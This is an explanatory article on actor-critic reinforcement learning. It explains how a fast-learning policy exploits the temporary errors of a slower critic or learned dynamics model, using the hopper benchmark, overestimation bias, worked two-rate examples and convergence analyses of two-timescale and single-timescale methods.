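# How policies exploit the temporary errors of a critic or learned model that learns more slowly than they do

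## What does it mean for a policy to outpace its critic?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the *state* of its environment and picks an *action*, and the environment returns a number, the *reward*, and a new state. The agent isn't told which action is right, so it has to discover a way of acting that collects a lot of reward over time. Many methods have it learn both how to act and an estimate of how good its actions are. It then uses the estimate to improve its behaviour, which takes far less work than trying everything out. This works well as long as the estimate is roughly right about the agent's current behaviour. If the behaviour changes faster than the estimate does, the agent can drift towards actions that only look good, and its real performance falls while its estimated performance keeps rising.

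A common test case is the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. It has a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot, connected by three hinges. According to the *Hopper* documentation from the Farama Foundation, which maintains a standard library of such environments, the state is 11 numbers: the height of the torso, four angles and six velocities. An action is three numbers between −1 and 1, the torques on the hinges. Each step lasts 0.008 seconds and earns the hopper 1 point for staying upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a thousandth of the summed squares of the torques. This torque penalty is at most 0.003, so it barely affects the reward. The episode ends when the torso sinks below 0.7 metres or tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), or after 1,000 steps (eight seconds).

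What the agent tries to maximise is the *discounted return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead (0.8 seconds for the hopper) counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The *policy*, or *actor*, is the rule that turns states into actions. In current systems it is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters $\phi$, and $\pi_\phi(s)$ denotes the three torques the hopper applies in state $s$.

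### The critic

The simplest way to judge an action is to take it, keep following the policy, and add up the rewards. This sum, the return, varies a lot between attempts, so actor-critic methods learn to estimate its expected value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. The learned estimate $Q_\theta$, usually a second neural network, is the *critic*.

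The superscript $\pi$ matters because an action's value depends on what the policy does afterwards. A hard push-off by the hopper is worth a few points if its policy makes it fall at every landing, but the same push in the same state can be worth hundreds if its policy lands well and keeps hopping. So whenever the actor changes, the values the critic should predict change too, even though the physics stays the same.

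The critic does not have to wait for the end of an episode to learn. The value of an action equals the reward it brings plus the discounted value of what the policy does next, a relation that goes by the name of the Bellman equation. Given one recorded step (state $s$, action $a$, reward $r$, next state $s'$), training pulls $Q_\theta(s,a)$ towards the *Bellman target*

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_{\theta'}\big(s', \pi_{\phi'}(s')\big)$$

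by shrinking the squared difference between the two. Say the hopper earned 2.5 points on a step and the critic puts 180 on what follows. The target is then 2.5 + 0.99 × 180 = 180.7, and a critic that had put 170 on the original action will raise its estimate. Only the 2.5 came from the environment. The rest is an earlier guess, and a mistake in it leaks backwards into the states that lead there. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, work out how this adds up. If each update leaves a residual $\delta$ in the Bellman equation, the critic ends up estimating the discounted sum of $r_i - \delta_i$ instead of $r_i$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a steady residual of 0.1 per step shifts the estimate by about 10 points.

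The primes in the formula stand for *target networks*. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) found in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* that training was often unstable when the network being trained also supplied its own targets. Their algorithm, DDPG, therefore computes targets with copies of the critic and actor. After every update, it moves each copy a small fraction $\tau$ of the way towards the original: $\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta + (1-\tau)\theta'$. At $\tau = 0.005$, the value Fujimoto and colleagues used, a copy needs about 140 of its own updates to close half of a gap to the original. Lillicrap and colleagues acknowledged that this slows the spread of new value estimates, but judged that the gain in stability far outweighed the delay.

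The recorded steps come from a *replay buffer*, a finite store of past experience that drops its oldest entries once it is full. Each update draws a random batch from it. Reusing old steps is valid because the reward and next state depend only on the environment, and the Bellman target takes the next action from the target actor, regardless of which policy recorded the step. But the buffer covers the states that older policies visited. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) measures the age of a recorded step by the number of updates since the agent took it. Its baseline is DQN, an Atari-playing agent that has no separate actor and takes whichever action its value network rates highest. DQN's standard buffer holds a million steps and the agent makes one update for every four steps, so the oldest entry comes from a policy 250,000 updates back.

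### How the actor uses the critic

DQN can compare all its joystick moves one by one. The hopper's torques vary continuously, and a search for the best triple at every step would be slow. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, have the actor take a small step uphill instead. Their theorem gives the slope of the expected return $J$ with respect to the policy's parameters:

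$$\nabla_\phi J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\nabla_\phi \pi_\phi(s)\; \nabla_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\phi(s)}\Big]$$

The factor $\nabla_a Q^\pi$ is the direction in which changing the torques would raise the return fastest. The factor $\nabla_\phi \pi_\phi$ converts that direction into changes to the network's parameters, and the expectation averages over the states the policy visits. The full expression is the *deterministic policy gradient*. The true $Q^\pi$ is unknown, so in practice the algorithm uses the critic $Q_\theta$ instead, and the actor moves its action in whatever direction increases $Q_\theta$. If $Q_\theta$ rises with foot torque when the hopper leans forward, the next version of the policy applies more foot torque there, whether or not the hopper has ever tried it.

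Silver and colleagues warn that updates based on an approximate critic may not follow the true gradient, or even increase the expected return. One of their conditions for safely replacing the true value function with a critic is that the critic's *slopes* at the actor's chosen action match the true slopes as closely as possible. Ordinary training instead fits the critic's *values* at recorded actions. An error of a single point over a narrow range of torques can reverse the direction of the actor's update, while overrating every action by 50 points leaves it unchanged.

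### A learned simulator in place of a critic

Some methods learn a model of the environment. For the hopper, this *learned dynamics model* takes the 11 state numbers and three torques and predicts the next 11 state numbers and the reward. The agent can apply its policy to the predicted state, feed the resulting action back into the model, and repeat this for any number of steps. The simulated sequence is called a *rollout*, and the policy can train on rollouts without running the real robot (or, for the hopper, the original simulator).

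Murphy's (2025) overview, *Reinforcement Learning*, describes learning a policy and a model together as a game between two players. One player chooses the policy $\pi$ to maximise its return inside the model. The other chooses the model to minimise its prediction error on the states and actions that $\pi$ visits in the real environment. An actor and a critic are related in the same way. The actor is trained to increase the critic's estimate, and the critic corrects that estimate using data from the states and actions the actor has visited. *Evaluator* here means any learned estimate that the policy is optimised against, whether a critic, a dynamics model or a reward model (a learned scorer that stands in for a reward no one can write down).

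A critic can fall behind the policy in a way that a dynamics model cannot. The hopper's physics stays the same when the hopper learns a new gait, so every old recording remains a correct example for the dynamics model. The model falls behind only because it has few examples from the states the new policy reaches. A critic has that problem too, but the correct value of an action also changes with the policy, even in states where data are plentiful.

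### Setting the relative speed

The most direct way to make one learner faster is to raise its *learning rate*, the size of the step it takes at each update. Silver and colleagues' algorithms use separate learning rates for the actor and the critic. One learner can also make more updates than the other. In *Deconstructing Actor-Critic*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count the actor's and critic's updates per environment step separately, and these counts give the *update ratio* between the two learners. In DDPG, each learner makes one update per environment step. Fujimoto and colleagues' TD3 updates the actor once for every two critic updates.

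Suppose each actor update moves the correct value of some action by 1 point, and each critic update closes a tenth of the gap between the critic's estimate and the correct value. With one update each per round, the gap levels off at 9 points, where the critic recovers as much per round as the actor adds. Ten critic updates per actor update reduce the gap to about half a point. Cutting the actor's learning rate tenfold instead reduces it to 0.9 points. Real critics do not close gaps at a fixed rate, but the example shows why the gap depends on the relative speed of the actor and critic, and why some gap remains as long as the actor keeps moving the correct value in one direction.

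This is why the usual advice, which Murphy repeats, is to give the critic a higher learning rate or more updates than the actor. If the difference is large enough, the critic has nearly caught up before each actor update; *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls such a critic "quasi-stationary". The general name for this approach is timescale separation.

Learning rate and number of updates are not fully interchangeable. Shah and colleagues tuned a pump controller built from a real water treatment plant's data, and multiplied either the actor's learning rate or its number of updates by up to 30. The choice made almost no difference for policies that draw actions from a beta distribution, which has built-in bounds. For Gaussian policies with a fast-learning critic, multiplying the actor's learning rate by ten made performance collapse, while multiplying its number of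 updates by ten left performance fairly stable. Their task is a series of one-off decisions with no states and no Bellman targets, so the result is only weak evidence of how large the difference would be for a hopper.

The critic also depends on the supply of fresh data between updates. Fedus and colleagues call the number of updates per new environment step the *replay ratio*; for DQN it is 0.25. This ratio is independent of the balance between actor and critic updates. An agent that updates its actor and critic ten times each per step still has an update ratio of one to one, but it trains both ten times as much on the same experience as it would with one update each. The extra updates add no data about actions the agent has not tried, so they cannot correct the critic's errors about those actions. Fedus and colleagues varied the age of the data for Rainbow, a descendant of DQN, on 14 Atari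 games, with the buffer at a million steps. Capping the oldest data at 25,000 updates instead of 250,000 raised the median score by about 17%, and letting it age to 2.5 million cut the score by 57%. Since they held the total number of updates fixed, the agents with fresher data also collected more of it, so the experiment cannot fully separate the benefit of fresher data from that of more data.

### Errors that pass and errors that stay

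Not all of a critic's error comes from falling behind. Write $\hat{Q}^{\pi}$ for the critic as it would be after unlimited further training on fresh data, with the policy frozen as it is now. Then

$$Q_\theta - Q^{\pi} \;=\; \underbrace{\big(Q_\theta - \hat{Q}^{\pi}\big)}_{\text{lag}} \;+\; \underbrace{\big(\hat{Q}^{\pi} - Q^{\pi}\big)}_{\text{lasting error}}$$

The *lag* is *transient error*, which more training would remove. Slowing the actor gives the critic time to correct it. *Lasting error* would remain however long the critic trained, typically because the network is too small or has the wrong form to represent the true values, so slowing the actor does not reduce it.

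Shah and colleagues offer some evidence on lasting error. They normally train the critic until its error on a batch drops below a threshold, which guards against undertraining. Even so, widening the critic's two layers from 64 units each to 256 made results more consistent across runs at every learning rate they tried. They attribute this to the larger network's capacity.

Whether a critic's error is temporary can also depend on the data. Murphy points out that a policy may favour an action that does not occur in the existing data for that state, which leaves nothing from which to predict the outcome. If a hopper is still practising, it applies the overrated torque and falls over, the fall enters the replay buffer, and the critic lowers its estimate. An agent that has to learn from a fixed dataset can't try the action and record the fall, so the same error becomes permanent.

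An experiment by Fujimoto and colleagues on the hopper gives an idea of how much changes in the policy contribute. They trained critics with target networks that updated at different speeds, including $\tau = 1$, where the target copies the critic without delay. When the policy was held fixed, the critic's estimates settled at every speed, although they were jumpier without the delay. When the policy kept learning from the critic, the fast-moving target networks led to wildly diverging estimates. The plots show only estimated values, so the estimates that settled may not have been correct.

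A policy outpaces its critic when its changes create new critic error faster than the critic's updates and the incoming data can correct it. TD3's buffer, for example, keeps the agent's entire history, so after a million steps of hopper training about half of each batch comes from policies at least 500,000 steps old. Each update on this mixture improves the critic's fit to the current policy a little, but then the policy changes again. The actor therefore learns from a critic fitted to earlier policies.

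## How does a policy turn an evaluator's error into its own behaviour?

A critic that lags behind its actor rates some actions too high and others too low. The actor moves towards the actions with the highest estimates, and an estimate can be high because the action is good or because the critic's error there happens to be positive. The policy therefore chooses overrated actions disproportionately often, so the errors don't cancel out, and the lag biases learning instead of only adding noise.

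### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose a hopper chooses between two torques that are both worth 10 points, and the critic independently estimates each at 9 or 11 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average. But the higher estimate is 9 only when both are 9, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is 11, so it averages 10.5, half a point more than either torque is worth.

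Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the size of this bias for Q-learning, the family of methods that DQN belongs to. Its Bellman target uses the best-looking next action, $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. Suppose that $n$ actions are equally good and that each estimate has an independent error, spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The largest of the $n$ errors then averages

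$$\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

and the target is too high by $\gamma$ times that amount. With errors of up to 1 point, the formula gives 0.33 for two actions, 0.67 for five and 0.89 for the 18 joystick moves of an Atari game. The bias disappears if the best action leads the second best by more than $2\varepsilon$, since the errors can then no longer change which action comes out on top. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected little bias in board games, where few moves are good, and a lot in navigation, where many moves are about equally good. The hopper resembles navigation in this respect, because neighbouring torques have nearly the same value. (Their estimates also tend to share errors, so the formula does not carry over exactly.)

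A steady error in the Bellman target adds up over many steps, so the two-thirds of a point here grows to about 66 points at $\gamma = 0.99$. Thrun and Schwartz saw something similar in a simulated robot with five moves and a reward of 1 for reaching its goal. With one type of network, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no true value could be above 1. Even with the approximator that worked best, learning failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98, the highest they tried.

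The same effect occurs outside reinforcement learning. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes it in business decisions, where the option with the highest estimated value is worth less on average than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) relates it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

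Errors can cause overestimation even if they are not random or independent. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, consider $m$ equally good actions whose estimates are right on average across the actions but have a mean squared error of $C$. They prove that the highest estimate is then too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$, wherever the errors come from. Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, include lag among the sources of error, because ongoing changes to the policy make the critic's old estimates invalid.

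A small change to the two-torque example shows that selection causes the bias. If we pick the torque with one set of estimates and score it with a second, independent set, the score averages exactly 10. Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025) tested the role of selection in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator*, using a toy environment with a few states. They added zero-mean noise to the values whenever they computed a target. The learned values settled above the optimal ones when the target took the maximum over actions, but the noise had very little effect when the target averaged over the current policy's actions.

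### Climbing a slope instead of taking a maximum

This result does not rule out the same problem in actor-critic methods such as DDPG and TD3, whose targets use the actor's own next action and contain no maximum. Omura and colleagues drew new noise for every target, so the policy could not adapt to it. A neural network critic's errors last for many updates, which gives the actor time to shift toward actions the critic overrates.

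Fujimoto and colleagues prove that even a single small step is enough for overestimation. They compare two updates of the same length from the same policy $\pi$. One follows the critic's slope and leads to a policy $\pi_{\text{approx}}$. The other follows the slope of the true value function, which no real agent knows, and leads to $\pi_{\text{true}}$. Averaged over the states the policy visits, three inequalities hold:

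$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\big[Q_\theta(s,\pi_{\text{approx}}(s))\big] &\ge \mathbb{E}\big[Q_\theta(s,\pi_{\text{true}}(s))\big] \\
\mathbb{E}\big[Q_\theta(s,\pi_{\text{true}}(s))\big] &\ge \mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi(s,\pi_{\text{true}}(s))\big] \\
\mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi(s,\pi_{\text{true}}(s))\big] &\ge \mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi(s,\pi_{\text{approx}}(s))\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The top line holds because no other small step of that length raises the critic's estimate as much as a step along the critic's own slope. The bottom line makes the same point about the true value. The middle line is an assumption: after the ideal update, the critic's estimate is on average not too low. Chaining the three together gives

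$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q_\theta(s,\pi_{\text{approx}}(s))\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi(s,\pi_{\text{approx}}(s))\big]$$

so the critic overestimates the policy that its own slope produced, or at best gets it right.

The proof needs small steps, because a slope is only guaranteed to be the best direction nearby, and it needs the two updates to have equal length. For ordinary updates, whose length depends on how steep the slope is, Fujimoto and colleagues replace the middle line with the stricter condition that the critic must be exactly right on average for every policy on a stretch between the old policy and the ideal update.

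Much of the argument depends on the middle line. A critic that is too low everywhere can break the chain, and TD3 exploits this by deliberately using low estimates. The true value function in the proof is the old policy's, so the result concerns what the new action is worth if the hopper then returns to its old behaviour.

Fujimoto and colleagues do not say how large the overestimation is, but for small steps the inequalities give a minimum. Let $g_\theta$ and $g_\pi$ be the slopes of the estimated and true objectives with respect to the policy's parameters, $\omega$ the angle between them and $\alpha$ the length of the step. To first order, the overestimation is at least

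$$\alpha\,\big(\lVert g_\theta\rVert + \lVert g_\pi\rVert\big)\,(1-\cos\omega)$$

If both slopes are 10 points per unit and their directions are 60 degrees apart, a step of 0.01 produces at least 0.1 points of overestimation. If the slopes have the same direction, this minimum is zero, however wrong the critic's values are.

Critics often have inaccurate slopes because ordinary training does not check them. In *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, Na and Lee (2026) trained a DDPG critic on a task with one state and an action between −1 and 1, where only actions close to 0.5 earn a reward. The critic's estimates rose and fell irregularly across the whole range, and each bump gives the actor a direction to follow. The true reward is flat almost everywhere, so any slope the critic has in those flat regions is false. This is an extreme case, but robot tasks that only reward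 success have much the same shape.

Fujimoto and colleagues also checked whether the overestimation occurs in practice. They trained DDPG on the hopper and on a two-legged walker, and compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the discounted return the policy obtained over 1,000 episodes. The estimate was clearly too high on both tasks.

### How an overrated action enters the next target

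If the critic doesn't remove an overestimate before the next update, the error can spread, because the critic's training targets depend on the actor's choices. Suppose the critic overrates a hard push-off in some landing position by 10 points, and the actor learns to use it there. Whenever training replays a step that ended in that position, the Bellman target includes the overrated value of the push-off. With a discount factor of 0.99, the action before the landing becomes overrated by 9.9 points. After enough updates, an action 100 steps earlier is overrated by 3.7 points. The actor then also learns to steer towards the landing position, because the critic overrates the actions that lead there.

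Underestimates do not spread in this way. The actor avoids underrated actions, so their estimates rarely enter a target. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore consider underestimation a much smaller problem than overestimation.

An action's estimated value can also inflate itself. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how this happens in Q-learning when a network treats consecutive, similar-looking states alike. A reward raises the action's estimated value in both the current state and the next one. The action then has the highest value in the next state, so the next target uses that value and raises the estimate again. If the agent keeps replaying one such step with reward $r$, the estimate climbs towards $r/(1-\gamma)$. For a hopper step worth 2.5 points, with $\gamma = 0.99$, this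 is 250, the value of hopping well forever, even if the hopper is about to fall.

Chen and colleagues looked for this loop in the Atari game *Alien*. The next action the critic rated highest matched the action just taken far more often than chance would predict, which is about 2 times in a batch of 32 with 18 possible moves. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because *Alien* takes place in a maze, where the right move is often to keep going the same way, so a perfect critic would also show many matches.

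Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, tested this more directly using SAC, an actor-critic method with a partly random policy. Their agent collected 1,000 random steps in a simple task, spinning an object with a simulated finger, and then trained for up to 100,000 updates without any new data. The critic's estimates started at a reasonable level but later diverged drastically, even for the recorded actions. When the researchers forced the actor to stay close to the recorded actions, the estimates diverged much less. This fits the account above, in which the problem starts when the actor picks actions the critic has never seen tested. But some divergence remained, and using the lower of two critics' estimates in the target didn't remove the problem either. They conclude that bias from selection doesn't fully explain the divergence, and suspect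 that momentum in the optimiser (its tendency to continue in the direction of recent updates) makes the growth worse.

Overestimation only does harm when it differs between actions, because a uniform error leaves the actor's choices unchanged. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver found that DQN's scores on Atari dropped when its overestimates began to rise sharply. They changed only the target, using the current network to choose the next action and the older target copy to score it. The estimates came down and learning became much more stable, so the overestimates were probably a cause of the drop.

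### A worked example with two learning rates

As an illustration, suppose an action is a single number $a$ with true value $-a^2/2$, so the best action is 0. The critic adds a false slope $e$, so its estimate is $-a^2/2 + e\,a$. The estimate is exact at $a = 0$, and its errors at $a$ and $-a$ cancel. But it is highest at $a = e$, which is a *spurious peak*, an action the critic rates highly although its true value is low.

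At each step the actor moves along the critic's slope, which is $e - a$, and the critic removes a fraction $\beta$ of its false slope. Both use the old values:

$$a \leftarrow a + \alpha\,(e - a), \qquad e \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,e$$

The example starts at $a = 0$ and $e = 1$, with a fast actor ($\alpha = 0.5$) and a slow critic ($\beta = 0.1$). For each step, the table shows how much the estimate changed according to the critic the actor was following at that step.

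| Step | False slope $e$ | Action before and after | Change in estimate | Change in true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0 → 0.500 | +0.375 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.500 → 0.700 | +0.060 | −0.120 |
| 3 | 0.810 | 0.700 → 0.755 | +0.005 | −0.040 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.755 → 0.742 | +0.0003 | +0.010 |

By step 3 the policy has lost about 0.285 of true value, although the critic has rated every move as an improvement. At step 4 the spurious peak has moved down to 0.729, below the current action, so the policy follows it back towards zero. The critic rates this move as an improvement too, so its ratings don't show whether the policy is getting better or worse.

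With the rates swapped ($\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$), the action goes to 0.1, 0.14 and 0.151 before it turns back, and the largest loss is about 0.011. The critic starts with the same error but corrects most of it before the actor moves far.

The action after $t$ steps adds up the actor's responses to all earlier values of $e$. This is a geometric sum, and for $\alpha \neq \beta$ it comes to

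$$a_t = \alpha\,\frac{(1-\beta)^t - (1-\alpha)^t}{\alpha - \beta}$$

Swapping $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changes the sign of both the numerator and the denominator, so the fraction stays the same and only the factor $\alpha$ in front differs. The two runs therefore have the same shape and turn around at the same step, but with the fast actor the action strays 5 times as far, and the loss, which is proportional to the square of the action, is 25 times as large.

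When the actor's and critic's learning rates are both small, the furthest point depends almost entirely on their ratio. It is about 0.37 if the two learn equally fast and about 0.01 if the actor is 100 times slower.

All of this relies on the critic eventually correcting its error. With $\beta = 0$, the false slope stays at 1 and the formula becomes $a_t = 1 - (1-\alpha)^t$. The action approaches 1, where the loss is 0.5, and stays there. A slower actor only takes longer to arrive, passing 0.9 after 22 steps with $\alpha = 0.1$ compared with 4 steps with $\alpha = 0.5$. *Warm-Start Actor-Critic* (Wang, Lin and Zhang, 2023) proves a related result for agents that start from a pre-trained policy: if the errors in the updates have a bias that does not average out, a gap to the best possible performance remains, even if the starting policy was good.

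### What the example leaves out

The example has a single error that only shrinks, but a real critic keeps making new errors as the policy reaches unfamiliar states and the correct values change. Suppose each step added 0.05 to the false slope. The slope would then settle at $0.05/\beta$, which is 0.5 for the slow critic and 0.1 for the fast one, and the action would settle at the same value whatever the actor's speed. Slowing the actor therefore doesn't help against errors that keep arriving at a steady rate, unless the actor's own movement creates them.

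The critic in the example also corrects itself at the same rate wherever the actor goes, whereas in real training the correction depends on data. The actor tends to try actions that the critic overrates, and so collects the data needed to correct the error. Omura and colleagues even see some early overestimation as useful because it makes the agent explore more. But a large replay buffer dilutes the new data. With a million steps stored and batches of 100, only about one batch in ten contains any of the latest thousand steps, so the actor can make many updates before the critic corrects the error.

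Bootstrapping can prevent the critic from correcting its overestimates. If the critic is trained on the true value of every action the agent tries, its estimates for overrated actions come down. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) tested this in *DisCor*, and the critic's error shrank in the states the policy visited until learning had converged. When they used Bellman targets instead, the error often grew in the states the policy visited most, for long stretches of training, even though they gave the algorithm every possible transition to learn from.

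They explain this with a small tree of seven states in which the agent starts at the root and earns a reward only at the leaves. The agent passes through the root on every attempt but reaches any particular leaf much less often, so the critic learns the leaves' values slowly. The states above the leaves take their targets from these wrong values, so extra visits to the root only fit the critic more closely to a wrong target. In the worked example's terms, $\beta$ would differ from state to state, and in some states it would be negative for a time.

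## Must the critic learn faster than the actor?

The advice to train the critic faster than the actor goes back to convergence proofs from around 2000. Those proofs show that a much faster critic is enough for convergence, but not that it is necessary. Researchers have since proved convergence when the actor's and critic's step sizes stay in a fixed proportion, and even when the actor is far faster than the critic. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the critic and its data, and those assumptions largely determine whether a fast actor does any harm.

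### The case for a fast critic

The early proofs use *stochastic approximation*, the theory of learning rules that take many small, noisy steps. Let $\alpha_t$ be the size of the actor's step at time $t$ and $\beta_t$ the size of the critic's. Both shrink over time. They shrink slowly enough that the steps add up to infinity, so the learner can get anywhere, and fast enough that their squares have a finite sum, so the noise averages out. Two-timescale methods add one more condition:

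$$\frac{\alpha_t}{\beta_t} \to 0$$

For example, if the actor's step size is $\alpha_t = 1/t$ and the critic's is $\beta_t = 1/t^{0.6}$, the actor's step size is 2.5% of the critic's after 10,000 steps and 0.4% after a million. TD3's fixed update ratio never meets this condition.

Late in training, the policy is then nearly fixed relative to the critic, and the critic is nearly converged relative to the actor. *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin, 2022) calls these conditions "quasi-static" and "quasi-equilibrated". Together, the actor and critic imitate *policy iteration*, an older method that computes the exact values of a policy, switches to the actions that look best under those values, and repeats. In policy iteration, the policy can't exploit temporary errors because the method removes them before each change of policy.

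Konda and Borkar published a proof of this kind in 1999 for critics that store a separate value for every state. Konda and Tsitsiklis extended the approach to linear critics, which estimate a state's value as a weighted sum of fixed features (for the hopper, these might include the torso's height and speed) and learn only the weights. A slow policy is especially useful here because, as long as the policy stays fixed, the Bellman equation is linear in the values and a linear critic that learns from that policy's own data converges.

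These results are asymptotic, so they describe where learning ends up after unlimited time but not how far the critic lags behind the actor before then, when a policy could exploit the critic's errors.

### How much error a moving actor causes

*A Finite-Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor-Critic Methods* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2020) shows how large the lag can be after a finite number of steps. In its algorithm, the actor and a linear critic both update once after every step in the environment. The critic estimates the values of states rather than actions. If a step turns out better than the critic predicted, the critic raises its estimate for the state and the actor makes the action it just took more likely. If the step turns out worse, both do the opposite. The algorithm aims to maximize average reward per step instead of discounted return.

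The actor's step size is proportional to $t^{-\sigma}$ and the critic's to $t^{-\nu}$, with $0 < \nu < \sigma < 1$, so the actor's steps shrink faster. Let $\omega_k$ be the critic's weights at step $k$, and $\omega_k^*$ the weights it would reach if the policy stayed frozen as it is at that step. The distance between them is the lag, measured in weights. Wu and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{1}{1+t-\tau_t}\sum_{k=\tau_t}^{t}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \omega_k-\omega_k^*\rVert^2 \;=\; O\!\left(\frac{1}{t^{1-\nu}}\right)+O\!\left(\frac{\log t}{t^{\nu}}\right)+O\!\left(\frac{1}{t^{2(\sigma-\nu)}}\right)$$

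The left side is the average squared lag, excluding a short initial stretch $\tau_t$ that grows only like $\log t$. The $O$ notation omits constants that depend on the problem.

The first term reflects the critic's initial error and does not affect the overall speed of learning. The second term comes from noise. Individual samples are random and consecutive samples are similar, so the critic partly fits chance patterns in its recent data. Smaller critic step sizes (a larger $\nu$) reduce this error.

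The third term is the drift that the moving actor causes. One actor update shifts the policy by at most a constant times $\alpha_t$, and Wu and colleagues show that the correct weights $\omega^*$ then shift by at most another constant times that amount. Each critic update closes a share, proportional to $\beta_t$, of the gap between the critic's weights and $\omega^*$. The gap levels off where the two effects balance, at a size proportional to $\alpha_t/\beta_t = t^{-(\sigma-\nu)}$, and squaring this gives the drift term. If $\sigma = \nu$, the term doesn't shrink, so the bound no longer guarantees anything, though this doesn't prove that the critic fails.

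Slowing the actor reduces the drift, but the policy takes longer to improve. Wu and colleagues measure the policy's progress by the squared slope of the true average reward, which is zero when no small change to the policy would raise that reward. Their bound on this squared slope includes the critic's error and a term, $1/t^{1-\sigma}$, that accounts for how slowly the actor learns. The table shows the main terms after a million steps for three choices of the exponents, leaving out constants and logarithms.

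| $\sigma$ (actor) | $\nu$ (critic) | Actor's slowness | Noise | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.063 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.000001 |

The middle row is the best choice under this bound, because the largest term shrinks fastest when all three are equal. A squared slope of $\varepsilon$ then takes about $\varepsilon^{-2.5}$ steps, or 100,000 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Wu and colleagues compare this with methods that train a new critic from scratch before every actor update. The best proven figure for those was $\varepsilon^{-4}$, or 100 million steps. Such methods nearly eliminate the lag, but they throw away everything the old critic had learned, even if the policy has barely changed. (Both figures are upper limits, so the real difference may be smaller.)

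Even with the best step sizes, the slope shrinks only to a floor set by the linear critic's lasting error. A slope of zero doesn't guarantee a good policy either, since the actor may have stopped at a poor local optimum.

### When a constant ratio is enough

Olshevsky and Gharesifard (2022), in *A Small-Gain Analysis of Single Timescale Actor Critic*, let both step sizes shrink at the same rate, with $\beta_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$ and $\alpha_t = c/\sqrt{t}$ for a constant $c$. They prove that the critic's squared lag and the squared slope both fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, again down to a floor set by the critic's lasting error. Reaching a squared slope of $\varepsilon$ then takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates instead of $\varepsilon^{-2.5}$. They also point out that practitioners almost always use small, fixed step sizes for both learners, so a constant ratio is much closer to practice.

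Wu and colleagues' bound is more pessimistic because its drift term is calculated as if the actor always moved as fast as its step size allows. The actor's average movement actually shrinks as it approaches a point where the slope is zero, and so does the critic's lag that this movement causes. The random part of the actor's movement matters less, because small moves in opposite directions have effects on the correct values that mostly cancel.

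The actor follows the critic's estimates, not the true slope. Even where the true slope is zero, the actor can move a long way because the critic is wrong. This movement makes the critic lag further, which can push the actor further still. Olshevsky and Gharesifard handle this loop with a version of the small-gain theorem from control engineering. Roughly, a feedback loop settles down if any disturbance gets weaker each time it goes round. Their proof therefore needs a suitable $c$ and doesn't work for every constant ratio.

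A small extension of the earlier two-rate example shows how the ratio matters. There, the critic's false slope $e$ only shrank. Suppose now that each unit of movement by the actor adds $\kappa$ units of false slope in the direction of that movement. For small steps, the action $a$ (best at 0) and the false slope follow

$$\dot a = \alpha\,(e-a), \qquad \dot e = -\beta e + \kappa\,\dot a$$

where the dots stand for rates of change. Both return to zero exactly when

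$$\alpha\,(\kappa-1) < \beta$$

If $\kappa$ is 1 or less, every ratio of the actor's learning speed to the critic's is safe. At $\kappa = 1.5$, the actor can learn almost twice as fast as the critic, but at $\kappa = 3$ it has to learn less than half as fast. If the two learn equally fast at $\kappa = 3$, the action swings around zero, and each full swing is about 38 times as large as the last. So the critic doesn't always need to learn faster, but a ratio that is safe on one task can make the actor diverge on another.

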